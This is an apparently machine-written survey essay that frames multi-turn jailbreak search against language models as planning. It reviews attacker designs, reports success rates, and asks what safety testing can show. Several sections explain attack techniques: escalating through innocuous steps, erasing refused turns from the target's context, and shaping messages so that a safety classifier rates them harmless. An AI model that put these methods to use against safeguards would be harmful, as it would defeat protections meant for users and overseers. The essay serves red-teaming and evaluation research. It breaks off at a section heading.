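# Jailbreaking as a planning problem, and what planning attackers show about the coverage of safety testing

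## Jailbreaks, red teaming and the parts of a planning problem

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce output its developer trained it to withhold. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text before it. Safety training shifts that distribution so that the model usually refuses harmful requests. In *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreaks that run over several messages, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) list the main defences: training on preferences between replies, training on data from earlier attacks, and mechanisms that act while the model is in use. They judge these defences imperfect against attackers who adapt. In *There are Levels to It*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) give one explanation, taken from earlier work by Wei and colleagues,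 which is that developers train for helpfulness and harmlessness at once, and the two objectives conflict on some inputs.

Since 2024, many programs that search for jailbreaks have treated the search as a planning problem. The conversation has states, each message is an action, and an algorithm looks for a path from an ordinary opening to a violation. This description uses terms from both security testing and automated planning.

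### Target, attacker, judge and budget

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish two uses of it. One is to prove that a fault exists, which takes only one bad reply. The other is to produce a number for comparing two models or two attack methods, and then it matters a great deal how the tester arrived at the number.

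The target, which many papers call the "victim", is the language model under test along with its settings, such as the operator's standing instructions and the amount of randomness in the choice of tokens. The attacker is the person, program or model that chooses the messages. The judge decides whether a reply counts as a violation, or scores how close it comes. It can be a human rater, a search for certain strings of text, or another language model.

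The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test goals for which the attacker gets a reply that the judge counts as a violation. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals rather than attacks. If an attacker sends a hundred messages toward one goal and gets a single violation, that goal counts as a full success.

An attack success rate (ASR) means little without the query budget, which is the number of messages, retries and fresh conversations the attacker may use on one goal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 392, that is 0.98. The figure 392 comes from a real comparison. A study of a Llama 2 chat model reported an ASR of 0.89 for a method that varies the target's sampling settings and 0.31 for one that optimises a string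 of characters appended to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues later found that the first rate was based on 392 sampled replies per goal and the second on only one. The two rates estimate different quantities, so the gap between them doesn't show which method is better.

The same message can also succeed on one run and fail on the next, because the target samples its replies. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) therefore proposes sending each attack m times, with no chat history, and averaging the results to get that attack's success rate. This average estimates p in the formula above.

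Judges make mistakes too. Write α for the true probability of a violation, TPR for the share of real violations that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. For single attempts the expected ASR is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two equally safe targets, both with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected ASR is 0.46 for the first target and 0.60 for the second, because the judge misses more violations on the first and raises more false alarms on the second.

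A single-turn attack puts the whole attempt into one message. Li and colleagues count an attack as multi-turn only if it has at least two messages with the target's replies to them, or several conversations that the attacker coordinates toward one jailbreak. They exclude a single message that contains an invented dialogue. The distinction is less clear for methods that improve a prompt over many rounds. Belaire and colleagues note that in some well-known methods of this kind, each round is a separate attempt and the target never sees the earlier ones. From the target's side, such a method is a single-turn attack tried many times. Yet Li and colleagues include a tree search over candidate prompts in their multi-turn list because information from one branch guides the others.

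A multi-turn attack can follow an open-loop plan, in which the attacker fixes the sequence of messages in advance, or a closed-loop plan, in which the attacker adapts the messages to the model's replies. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing scripted attacks are rigid, and that attackers that improvise turn by turn often drift into side topics because nothing ties the intermediate steps to the final goal. Fixing both problems would require a plan that stays directed at the goal while adapting to the replies, and planning theory offers several formal versions of such a plan.

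### From plans to policies

In the simplest version, classical planning, nothing is uncertain. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, a paper on joining language models to older planning software, define a problem by five parts:

- a finite set of states S;
- an initial state s₀ in S;
- a set of goal states G within S;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function f, where f(s, a) is the state that follows when the planner takes action a in state s.

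Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which hold afterwards. With blocks on a table, for example, the state records which block stands on which, and moving a block has the precondition that nothing lies on top of it. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is applicable in the state the previous one produced, and the last one reaches the goal G. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2017) describes the states and actions as a directed graph, in which a plan is a path from the initial state to a goal.

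Liu and colleagues note that most planners of this type are sound, meaning that every plan they return is correct, and complete, meaning that they will return a plan if one exists. Completeness matters for safety testing because a complete planner that runs to the end and finds nothing has proved that no path to the goal exists within its model of the problem. An unsuccessful search for jailbreaks does not prove that none exist, because a conversation can supply only some of the five parts of a planning problem.

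A Markov decision process, or MDP, allows for chance by replacing f with transition probabilities. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. The MDP also replaces the goal set with a reward R, a number attached to each step, and adds a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

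A fixed sequence of actions is now a poor answer, because the planner cannot know which state it will be in two steps later. The answer is a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a distribution over actions) for every state. *MJ* (2026), which trains an attacker model for multi-turn jailbreaks, states the aim in the usual form: find the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where rₜ is the reward at turn t. The best achievable value from a state s satisfies the equation

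V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

with the sum running over all possible next states s′. The term V(s′) is what makes this planning. It credits an action for the position it leads to, even when the action earns nothing by itself.

Belaire and colleagues map red teaming onto these parts. Their state is the conversation so far (other systems record less, or something else), their action is the next message, and T is the target's probability of giving a particular reply. The target writes one token at a time, so this probability is the chance of the first token given the conversation, times the chance of the second given the conversation and the first token, and so on to the end of the reply. In *MJ*, the reward at each turn is the judge's score, with a penalty of −1 whenever the attacker model, which has some safety training, refuses to write the attack. *Reject,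 Remember, Retry* (2026) uses one decision per turn in a finite-horizon MDP, meaning one with a limited number of turns.

All of this supposes that the planner knows which state it is in. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption. The planner receives observations that depend on the state without revealing it, and it keeps a belief state, which *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes as a probability distribution over all the states the system could be in. After each action and observation the planner updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

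new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′, a) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × old belief in s.

*Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) gives an example from network security in which a scan reports a machine's operating system but returns the same answer for Windows 2000 and Windows 2003. Suppose a planner initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to Windows 2000, 0.2 to Windows 2003 and 0.5 to Windows XP. If the scan returns the shared answer, that rules out XP and raises the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, but the planner still doesn't know which of the two the machine runs. A jailbreak attacker is arguably in a similar position, since it usually sees only text, not the operator's hidden instructions or the model's internals.

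### Planned intrusions, and what a conversation lacks

Computer security went through this sequence of models well before anyone applied it to chat. Penetration testing means breaking into one's own network to find its weak points, and in the late 1990s researchers began to describe possible intrusions as attack graphs, in which each attack step has preconditions and results. Hoffmann reports that Boddy and colleagues introduced this application to AI planning in 2005, and that the firm Core Security has used a planner in a commercial product since 2010. *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013) describes the Core Security model, in which each exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) becomes an action. The action's preconditions are a foothold on one machine, a network connection to a second machine, and the right operating system and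 service running there, and its effect is control of the second machine. Almost 300 remote exploits, written out separately for each operating system, gave about 1,800 actions, and off-the-shelf planners could handle medium-sized networks. A plan reaches its goal only if every exploit in it works, and according to the paper, not all of them do.

Later models accounted for that uncertainty. In *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann modelled the attacker's ignorance of the network as partial observation. Theirs was the most faithful model but the least practical. Hoffmann reports that problems with more than one machine were infeasible to solve whole, so the three researchers split the network into single-machine problems. Speicher and colleagues used an MDP as a compromise. In their example, an exploit succeeds with probability 0.5, does nothing with probability 0.49 and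 crashes the machine with probability 0.01, and the attacker tries to maximise the chance of reaching the goal within a budget.

Some recent systems still use classical planning. *ALFA-Chains* (Tulla, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) finds a chain of exploits through a simulated network of 20 machines in 0.01 seconds. *From Sands to Mansions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) plans over more than 5,500 attack actions extracted from existing tools. One of these actions, stealing stored passwords, requires administrator access and yields credentials, so a planner can follow it with any action that needs credentials. Both systems assume that the planner knows the environment in advance.

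The action rules for a network come from documentation, which records that a given flaw affects a given version of a given program. No document lists the conditions under which a language model will answer a question it ought to refuse. Liu and colleagues assume that a human expert writes down the preconditions and effects of every action in a domain, but no expert could do this for conversation. The sets of possible states and actions are also too large to write out. Belaire and colleagues call them infinite, and add that the reward for a successful attack may arrive only at the end of a long exchange.

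Some of the assumptions that Hoffmann finds in the network models also fail for jailbreaking. Those models are typically monotonic, meaning that an attacker who gains control of a machine never loses it, whereas a refusal in a conversation can end a promising line of attack. The simpler network models also assume that an exploit that fails once will fail again on the same machine. Repeating an attempt can work against a target that samples its replies, so any claim that planning helps an attacker has to account for what repetition alone can achieve. It is also unclear what an attacker should believe about the target before the first message. Hoffmann considered the choice of an initial belief wide open even for networks.

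The target's weights fix the transition probabilities, but the attacker has no short description of them to reason with. A network planner can examine thousands of paths before it interacts with a machine, whereas a jailbreak planner must either send messages to see how the target responds or rely on another model's prediction.

### The loop that multi-turn attacks share

Li and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026, found 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods, and wrote down one general procedure for them. For a single conversation it goes like this at each turn t:

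1. The attacker updates its strategy, using the previous strategy and the record of the conversation.
2. It draws the next message from its query policy, given the goal, the record and the current strategy.
3. The target replies, and the attacker adds the message and the reply to the record.
4. The judge scores a candidate output against the goal. In the simplest case the candidate is the latest reply.
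5. If the score reaches a threshold τ, the attack has succeeded and stops. If not, the loop starts again, and the attack fails once it has used up its N turns.

In MDP terms, the state is the record together with the strategy, the action is the message, the target determines the transition, and the judge replaces the goal test. An open-loop attack is the special case in which step 1 does not use the target's replies.

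The general version lets the attacker run several conversations at once, pass information between them, and assemble the candidate output from more than one conversation. The total number of messages is then the number of conversations open at each turn, added up over all turns. Ten turns with five conversations open throughout make fifty messages, so a paper that reports only a turn limit may leave most of the query budget unstated.

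Li and colleagues also distinguish the judge, which measures whether the attack met its goal, from the monitor, a safety mechanism that a company runs around its deployed model and that can intervene. Running the loop without a monitor tests only the model, and the product may behave differently.

### A toy model

A small example with invented probabilities shows the arithmetic of planning. It has four states: ordinary, engaged, refused and violation. Every conversation starts in "ordinary" and ends if it reaches "refused" or "violation".

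| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ask directly | Violation with probability 0.02, otherwise refused |
| Ordinary | Ask a related permitted question | Engaged with probability 0.6, otherwise refused |
| Engaged | Ask directly | Violation with probability 0.2, otherwise refused |

An attacker who asks directly at the start succeeds in 2% of conversations. With the two-step plan, the attacker asks the related question first and makes the direct request from the "engaged" state. Both steps have to work, so the plan succeeds in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of conversations, six times as many.

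The value equation gives the same result by working backward. If a violation earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and there is no discount (γ = 1), then V(engaged) = 0.2. V(ordinary) is 0.12, the larger of 0.02 for the direct request and 0.6 × 0.2 for asking the related question first. An attacker that looked only one message ahead would choose the direct request, because the related question has no chance of producing a violation by itself. Two steps remain better over a fairly wide range of numbers. With the other values fixed, they are better as long as a direct request from "engaged" succeeds more than one time in thirty (0.02 / 0.6) or, if a discount is added instead, as long as γ is above 1/6.

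Classical planning gets this example wrong if one deletes the probabilities, because both routes then reach "violation" and a planner that prefers the shortest path picks the direct request. Giving each action a weight of −ln p, where p is its chance of working, fixes this, because adding logarithms multiplies probabilities. The direct request then has a weight of 3.91 and the two-step route 0.51 + 1.61 = 2.12, so the path with the lowest weight is the one more likely to work. Hoffmann describes a rougher version of this method in Core Security's tool, which combines an exploit's success statistics and running time into a single weight.

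The toy model favors scripts because a refusal ends the conversation. The attacker never has to choose between two ways of continuing, so an open-loop plan does exactly as well as a closed-loop one. The sixfold advantage is also measured per conversation. The two-step plan can take two messages where the direct request takes one, so giving both attackers the same number of messages would narrow the gap. Finally, the toy attacker always knows when it has reached "engaged", whereas a real attacker must judge from the transcript alone what, if anything, marks that state.

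## What counts as a state of the conversation

The toy model assumed that every conversation in the "engaged" state had the same 0.2 chance of success on the next message. Whether one label can carry such a number depends on the Markov property, the requirement that a state include anything from the past that still matters. Write h for the history, meaning everything that has happened so far, and φ(h) for what the planner records of it. The record is Markov if any two histories h and h′ with the same record have the same prospects:

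if φ(h) = φ(h′), then P(next record, reward | h, a) = P(next record, reward | h′, a) for every action a.

Designers of planning attackers have chosen very different records, from the complete transcript down to a handful of labels.

### The whole transcript

The safest choice is to keep everything in the state, as Belaire and colleagues do in their hierarchical reinforcement learning system. In *MJ*, the starting state is the goal, and every later state includes the conversation. These records pass the Markov test because the target computes its reply from the text it is given. As long as the target stays the same, two identical transcripts give the same probabilities for the next reply.

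Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, include even more in the state. Their system, DialTree, keeps the goal, the complete dialogue and the private reasoning that the attacker model writes before each message. The state has to include the goal because the reward depends on it, and the same reply can be a violation for one goal and irrelevant to another. The reasoning doesn't help to predict the target's replies, because the target never sees it. Including it doesn't break the Markov property, but conversations with the same goal and dialogue become separate states if the reasoning differs.

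Full transcripts almost never repeat, so a planner that treats each one as its own state will visit nearly every state only once. One visit is too few to estimate a probability by counting outcomes. Attackers built on neural networks avoid this problem by generalising from similar texts, which amounts to merging states by a rule that nobody has written down.

The argument also depends on the condition "if the target stays the same". *To Survive, I Must Defect* (2025), which models a jailbreak as a game between attacker and target, includes the monitor's condition in the state along with the dialogue. It draws the initial state, including things such as the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), from a distribution the attacker doesn't control. Li and colleagues likewise begin every history with a prior context that contains any system prompt. An attacker at an ordinary chat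 window usually can't see the system prompt or the monitor. Li and colleagues distinguish monitors that inspect one turn, a whole session, or several linked sessions. If the monitor inspects linked sessions, the result of a message can depend on conversations outside the current transcript.

### Why the disposition to refuse is hidden

*Reject, Remember, Retry* describes the full state as the conversation in the target's context together with the target's disposition to refuse. The attacker observes only the conversation and the judge's outputs.

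The target's disposition comes from its weights and system prompt, which normally stay fixed during a conversation. An attacker without access to them has to infer the disposition from the replies, so the problem is partially observed. Even after two identical transcripts, the attacker's chances of success can differ because one target is stricter than the other.

Guo and colleagues describe their attacker as having full observability of the state, which is true as they define the state, but their definition leaves out the target's disposition. They trained the attacker against one small frozen model and then ran it on twelve others, so the transition probabilities for the same transcript changed with each target, and no field in the state recorded the change. The omission matters less than it might because the earlier refusals and answers in a transcript are indirect evidence about the disposition.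 An attacker that keeps the replies can use them to form a belief about it. If the state starts empty in each conversation, the attacker still loses whatever it learned in earlier conversations with the same target.

### A machine with a few states

At the other extreme is the finite state machine, a standard model from computer science. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, build their attack, RACE, around one. It has five parts, (S, Σ, δ, s₀, F):

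- S is a finite set of conversation states;
- Σ is the set of all possible queries;
- δ is the transition function, which gives the next state for each state and query;
- s₀ is the initial state, with no history;
- F holds the two final states, success and failure.

A turn limit N, set to 3 by default, completes the design. The rules are:

1. If the jailbreak succeeds, the machine enters the success state.
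2. If it doesn't succeed but the target goes along with the current turn, the machine advances from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁.
3. If the jailbreak and the current turn both fail, the machine stays in sᵢ.
4. If the turn limit passes without success, the machine enters the failure state.

This record fails the Markov test in several ways, some easier to repair than others. The rules depend on the target's reply, which is sampled, but δ takes only the state and the query as inputs. The same query from the same state can therefore advance the machine on one run and not on another, so δ should be a transition probability.

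The state also omits the number of turns used. With a limit of three, a conversation can reach s₁ after one advance, with two turns left, or after a refusal and then an advance, with one turn left. Both conversations get the same label, although their chances of success presumably differ. A turn counter would fix this, but the label would still record only the number of advances and not what the target wrote in those turns, which is the larger problem.

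RACE avoids most of the damage because the modules that write its messages still read the whole conversation. One module scores each candidate query by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the answer. Another uses the context and the failed exchange to write a revised query. The transcript therefore serves as the state, and the state machine only organises the attack. Ying and colleagues report average ASRs of 91.3% on a 50-request sample and 66.7% on HarmBench, a larger benchmark of harmful requests, but those figures are not evidence that a few labels alone would be enough.

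### The prompt without the reply

In *RL-JACK*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) leave the target's reply out of the state because including it would enlarge the state space and training would require more computation. The state is just the most recent prompt, starting with the original request. The attacker, a small trained network, reads this prompt and chooses one of ten rewriting strategies. A helper model then carries out the rewrite, and the new prompt becomes the next state. A run lasts at most five steps.

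For a fixed target, this record nearly passes the Markov test. Each prompt is a separate attempt, so the target's reply depends on that prompt alone, and the next prompt depends mainly on the current prompt and the chosen strategy. The test fails because the next prompt also depends on the previous strategy, which the state doesn't record (though the wording of the prompt may reveal it). The helper paraphrases the current prompt when the attacker picks the same strategy twice in a row, but blends it with a new one when the attacker switches to a new conversational setting.

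A record can be nearly Markov and still be a poor basis for decisions. RL-JACK is in the same state whether a given prompt draws a flat refusal or a reply that almost complies. Training makes up for some of this, because the reward comes from the target's replies and fits the policy to that target. But when the target is unfamiliar, its replies are the only evidence of how it tends to respond, and the policy never reads them. *RL-JACK* reports that its trained policies transfer between models, so they can still work without that evidence. The design would fail in a continuing conversation, where the target's next reply depends on its earlier ones.

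### A summary that the attacker keeps

*Reject, Remember, Retry* uses a short summary as the attacker's state instead of the full transcript. One language model writes the attacker's messages, and a second keeps the summary up to date. The summary is more detailed than a label and covers progress toward the goal, refusals and their reasons, and what the target has responded to.

The judge gives each reply a risk score from 0 to 100. If a turn fails to beat the best score so far, the program removes that exchange from the conversation it sends to the target, up to a retry limit, but keeps a note of it in the summary. The attacker and the target then have different histories. The program removed about half of all messages this way.

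The attacker treats the summary "as if it were a sufficient statistic", that is, as if it predicted what comes next as well as the full record would. The paper calls this an approximation and tries to measure how much it hurts performance. The cleaner of its two tests removes or replaces one part of the system at a time while keeping the judge, the prompts and the limit of 20 messages per run the same. It used 15 tasks against Llama 3 8B and 90 HarmBench tasks against GPT-4o. A task counted as a success if any of five runs succeeded, so each task allowed up to 100 messages.

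| What the attacker reads | Failed turns removed from the target's context | ASR over five runs | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary that includes failed turns | Yes | 51.1% | 6,092 |
| Transcript, plus the judge's reasons for each rejection | Yes | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| Transcript only | Yes | 36.1% | 7,570 |
| Summary | No | 35.6% | 6,201 |

The first two rows compare an attacker that uses the transcript with one that uses a summary instead, and in both the attacker learns about its failures. The summary scores 2.8 points higher, but a single task in the set of 15 moves the average over the two task sets by 3.3 points, so the result is better read as no measurable loss than as a gain. The summary uses about 3% fewer tokens. The paper's headline saving of 20% is relative to the third row, where the attacker forgets its failures.

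The second and third rows are relevant to the hidden disposition. In both, the target never sees the rejected exchanges again, so they can't affect its later replies. An attacker that already knew the target's transition probabilities would gain nothing by remembering those exchanges. Yet remembering them raised the ASR from 36.1% to 48.3%, probably because a failed attempt is evidence about what this target refuses, which is the kind of information a belief state holds. The paper gives a simpler version of this explanation, which is that an attacker without memory probably keeps sending similar messages.

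The other test compares a small attacker model using the summary with three earlier methods running on a larger attacker model. The six targets came from the Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 families and were released in 2024. On the HarmBench tasks, the small attacker beat the best of the three methods on every target, with 36.7% against 15.6% on GPT-4o but only 13.3% against 12.2% on Claude 3 Haiku. On the set of 15 tasks, it did worse than the best earlier method on GPT-4o (26.7% against 40.0%) and GPT-4o mini (33.3% against 40.0%), and tied with it on Llama 3 70B. The methods also differ in their instructions and in how they handle refusals, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the summary.

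Compression did cause one recognisable kind of failure. In some unsuccessful attacks, the attacker kept changing direction, and the summary recorded the new topic as the productive one. The summary preserved recent progress but not whether that progress led toward the original goal. The paper suggests adding an explicit measure of distance from the task but does not test one.

### An explicit belief state

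*Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker, GALA, with a "belief state", a structured record that a language model updates after every reply. The record includes the stage of the conversation, a progress score between 0 and 1, the information gathered and still missing, the strategies tried so far, and whether the latest reply was a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

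GALA's record is a belief only in the everyday sense, because each field holds a single value. A belief state in a POMDP would assign probabilities, say 0.7 to a strict target and 0.3 to a lenient one, and each refusal would shift them. GALA's record can't represent uncertainty about whether the last reply was a partial answer or a polite refusal, so the planner has no formal way to choose a message whose reply would resolve that uncertainty.

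The progress score is also somewhat suspect. *Reject, Remember, Retry* tested whether its risk score predicted success on a later turn. On HarmBench, conversations that scored above the lowest fifth of the scale were two to five times as likely to succeed later, but further increases added little. Conversations that reached the top fifth without a violation later succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those whose best score was between 40 and 60. Some of that gap may come from the program's rule, since almost no later turn can beat a very high score. GALA's score measures something slightly different, but a planner that used either score as its state would group together conversations with quite different chances of success.

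There is also no direct evidence that keeping the belief record helps GALA. With its learning features switched off, GALA reached an ASR of 0.80 on Llama 3.1 8B, the same as GOAT, an earlier attacker that carries the whole conversation forward. The two systems differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Chen, Yu and colleagues show that the record depends on the model that writes it. When they replaced their 72-billion-parameter attacker model with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the full system's ASR on the same target fell from 0.87 to 0.51. The weaker model underrated progress and sometimes marked partial compliance as refusal, particularly when the text was long or complex. It also wrote worse messages, and the experiment doesn't show how much each problem lowered the ASR. GOAT's ASR fell further, to 0.34.

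### Two transcripts under one label

The toy model can show what merging costs. Suppose that "engaged" covers two kinds of transcript. From the first, a direct request succeeds with probability 0.35, and from the second with probability 0.05. If the two are equally common, a planner that sees only the label observes

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.20,

which is the number the toy model used. No conversation of either kind actually has a 20% chance. The planner's estimate for the whole two-step plan, 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12, is nevertheless correct, so merging does no harm as long as the attacker always does the same thing and the mixture stays the same.

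Both conditions can easily fail. If a share w of "engaged" conversations are of the first kind, the label's success rate is 0.05 + 0.30w. For an opening question that leads to the first kind in only one of every five engaged conversations, the rate is 0.11. The value of "engaged" therefore depends on how the attacker got there, which the Markov property rules out.

The loss also grows when the attacker has a choice. If a slower route succeeds with probability 0.10 from either kind, the planner that merges them always makes the direct request, because its average success probability of 0.20 is higher. A planner that can tell the kinds apart makes the direct request from the first and takes the slower route from the second, which raises the average to 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.225.

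The error is larger when the attacker can retry. Suppose the attacker can restore a transcript and resend the final message up to ten times. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the attacker would succeed in 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of cases. The true figure, averaged over the two kinds of transcript, is 1 − (0.65¹⁰ + 0.95¹⁰)/2, or 69%. It is lower because the attacker usually succeeds early on the easy transcripts, so most of the remaining attempts are on the hard ones.

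A safety tester faces the same difficulty as an attacker. Ten attempts from a transcript of the second kind will all fail about 60% of the time, compared with about 1% for the first kind. A tester who tried only the second kind might therefore mark "engaged" as tested and safe. More attempts from the same transcript wouldn't correct the mistake. A hundred would give an estimated success rate near 5%, plus or minus about four points, which is fairly precise for that transcript but wrong for the label as a whole. Testing only the first kind would make the label look almost twice as dangerous as it is on average.

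In this example a finer label would solve the problem, because the two kinds of conversation differ in their text. If the transcripts were identical and the targets differed, with a lenient target behind half of the conversations and a strict one behind the rest, the arithmetic would be the same, but the attacker couldn't tell the cases apart before making its request. It could do better only by keeping a belief about which target it faces and updating it after each reply. After one failed request, the probability that the target is lenient drops from 0.5 to 0.41, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds drops from 0.20 to 0.17. After ten failures that chance is below 0.06, while the merging planner still estimates it at 0.20.

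### States inside the model

All the records so far describe the conversation, but some work on jailbreaks uses "state" to mean something inside the model. The two kinds of state require different kinds of access. Li and colleagues define black-box access as seeing only inputs and outputs, and white-box access as also being able to use internal signals such as attention scores and hidden states.

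An attacker using conversational states generally needs only black-box access. To delete a failed turn, the attacker must also control the list of messages that the target receives. Many programming interfaces allow this because the client sends the whole list with each request. As a defence, *Reject, Remember, Retry* suggests that a service could keep its own record of refused or abandoned exchanges and make it available to the model or a monitor.

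A state can also be a token prefix, a much finer unit, so that every partial reply is a state and the next token is a transition. To search these states for violations, a planner needs the target's token probabilities, or at least a way to continue a reply from a chosen point. Prefixes of the attacker's own prompt need no special access, but there are too many to search without guidance. *RL-JACK* considered an attacker that adds one token at a time and calculated that a vocabulary of 60,000 gives 60,000¹⁰ ten-token prompts, or about 6 × 10⁴⁷. Changing one token also barely alters a prompt's meaning, so *RL-JACK* chooses among whole rewriting strategies instead.

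Reading a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, requires white-box access. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe safety behaviour as a path through an unobserved internal space, with a boundary between a refusing region and a compliant one. They treat the internal state as an analytical construct and the dialogue as its observable proxy. Their test framework, STAR, changes only the dialogue. They also took internal measurements, and report that the model drifts away from refusal-related representations as the conversation goes on.

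An ordinary language model has no separate memory that changes from turn to turn. Its weights and the full text, including the system prompt, determine its activations. Someone who could work out everything the weights imply would therefore learn nothing more from the activations than from the complete transcript. A planner with less computing power might merge transcripts better by treating two as one state if they produce similar activations. Testing whether similar activations mean similar chances of a violation would still require repeated sampling from both transcripts.

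## Actions, predicted replies and the test for success

A planner uses what it knows from the state to choose from a set of possible actions. An attacker can choose single tokens, whole messages, or broad tactics that another model turns into messages. It can also make control decisions, such as whether to continue, retry or start again.

### From tokens to tactics

The table counts the possible open-loop plans at each level for an attack of five messages, each 100 tokens long, written with the 60,000-token vocabulary from *RL-JACK*'s estimate. It assumes ten tactics and a control decision with two options.

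| Level | Choices per decision | Decisions | Possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 60,000 | 500 | about 10²³⁸⁹ |
| Message | about 10⁴⁷⁸ | 5 | about 10²³⁸⁹ |
| Tactic | 10 | 5 | 100,000 |
| Control | 2 | 5 | 32 |

The token and message rows have the same total because they describe the same set of texts. Choosing whole messages instead of tokens means fewer decisions, but each decision has an enormous number of options. In *MTSA* (2025), a method for safety training through multi-turn red teaming, the attacker's action in each round is its next question. Attackers of this kind narrow the options by having a language model write the message, which effectively excludes anything that model is unlikely to write from the search.

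Tactics make the set small by giving up control over the wording. The planner picks a tactic g, and a separate writer produces message a with probability π(a | s, g). From the planner's side, the transition probability is then

T(s, g, s′) = Σ π(a | s, g) × T(s, a, s′),

summed over all messages a. A tactic's chance of success is therefore an average over the messages that the writer might produce. If a weaker writer takes over, the value of the same tactic can fall even though the target hasn't changed. A failed tactic may also just be a badly written one.

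The smallest set of actions is control decisions, which determine whether the attack retries a turn or continues. In *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, a controller compares each reply with the behaviour predicted in the plan for that step. If the reply is close enough, the attack continues. Otherwise, the system rewrites the message for the same turn and overwrites the failed attempt. *Reject, Remember, Retry* also discards failed turns, but it does so by applying a fixed rule to the judge's score, without a controller that chooses whether to retry or continue.

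### One policy to guide, another to write

Belaire and colleagues use both tactics and tokens as actions. Their high-level policy reads the goal and the conversation and produces a guide, a short instruction about the approach to take. The low-level policy reads the conversation and the guide, but not the goal, and writes the message one token at a time. In one version, Template-HL, the high-level policy picks one of ten prewritten guides and fills in a topic. In the other, LLM-HL, it writes the guide as free text, so the set of tactics is again unlimited.

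The high-level reward for a turn is R(reply) − R(message), where R is the probability that LlamaGuard, a model trained to detect harmful text, assigns to the label "unsafe". A reply rated 0.9 gives a reward of 0.7 after a message rated 0.2, but a reward of 0 after a message rated 0.9, so training favours messages that look harmless by themselves. Later rewards are discounted only slightly, because the discount factor γ is 0.99.

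This objective differs slightly from the attack success rate (ASR). Five turns that each earn 0.3 total about 1.47 after discounting, which is more than a single turn that earns 0.9, even if only the single turn contains a violation.

Training the low-level policy also requires working out which tokens earned the reward. The system considers only the five tokens that get the most weight in LlamaGuard's attention. It blanks out each of them, and each pair, since two words can carry a meaning together. It then recomputes the reward for each of the 15 resulting versions of the message and credits the blanked tokens with the difference. A further term rewards similarity to the guide, so that the low-level policy learns to follow it.

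This calculation keeps the target's reply fixed and reruns only LlamaGuard. The credit therefore measures how a token changes LlamaGuard's scores, not whether the target would have answered differently without that token.

Belaire and colleagues tested LLM-HL on HarmBench goals with a limit of five turns. They ran each test twice, once giving the target only the latest message and once giving it the whole conversation.

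| Target | What the target sees | LLM-HL | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Latest message | 75.2% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Whole conversation | 62.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Latest message | 35.0% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Whole conversation | 41.0% | 20.0% |

The lead over earlier methods is largest when the whole conversation is visible to the target, partly because some earlier methods do much worse in that setting. WildTeaming, which combines known tactics into new prompts, fell from 65.0% to 10.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. On GPT-4o, with 30 turns and the whole conversation visible, LLM-HL reached 55.0%, Template-HL 43.5% and the best earlier method 35.3%. Small gaps in the 30-turn results are weak evidence, because the paper's two tables of these results differ by up to ten points for the same method and target.

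To see what each level contributes, Belaire and colleagues trained the system with one level frozen. On Llama 3.1 8B, the full system scored 75.2%. A trained writer with an untrained guide scored 47.0%, a trained guide with an untrained writer scored 40.7%, and a writer with no guide scored 31.2%. Training the guide adds about 28 points, which looks like good evidence for planning.

But 75.2% is also the system's score against a target that sees only the latest message, so the comparison apparently used that setting. An earlier message can't prepare such a target for a later one, so the gain has to come from better individual messages or from the attacker learning during the conversation what the target refuses. Guides do seem to help when the target sees the whole conversation, since over 30 turns on Llama 3.1 8B the writer alone scored 35.0% and LLM-HL scored 95.0%. There is no comparison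 with an attacker trained with γ = 0, which would keep the guides and remove only the credit for later turns, so it's hard to say how much of the advantage comes from foresight.

### Asking the target or simulating it

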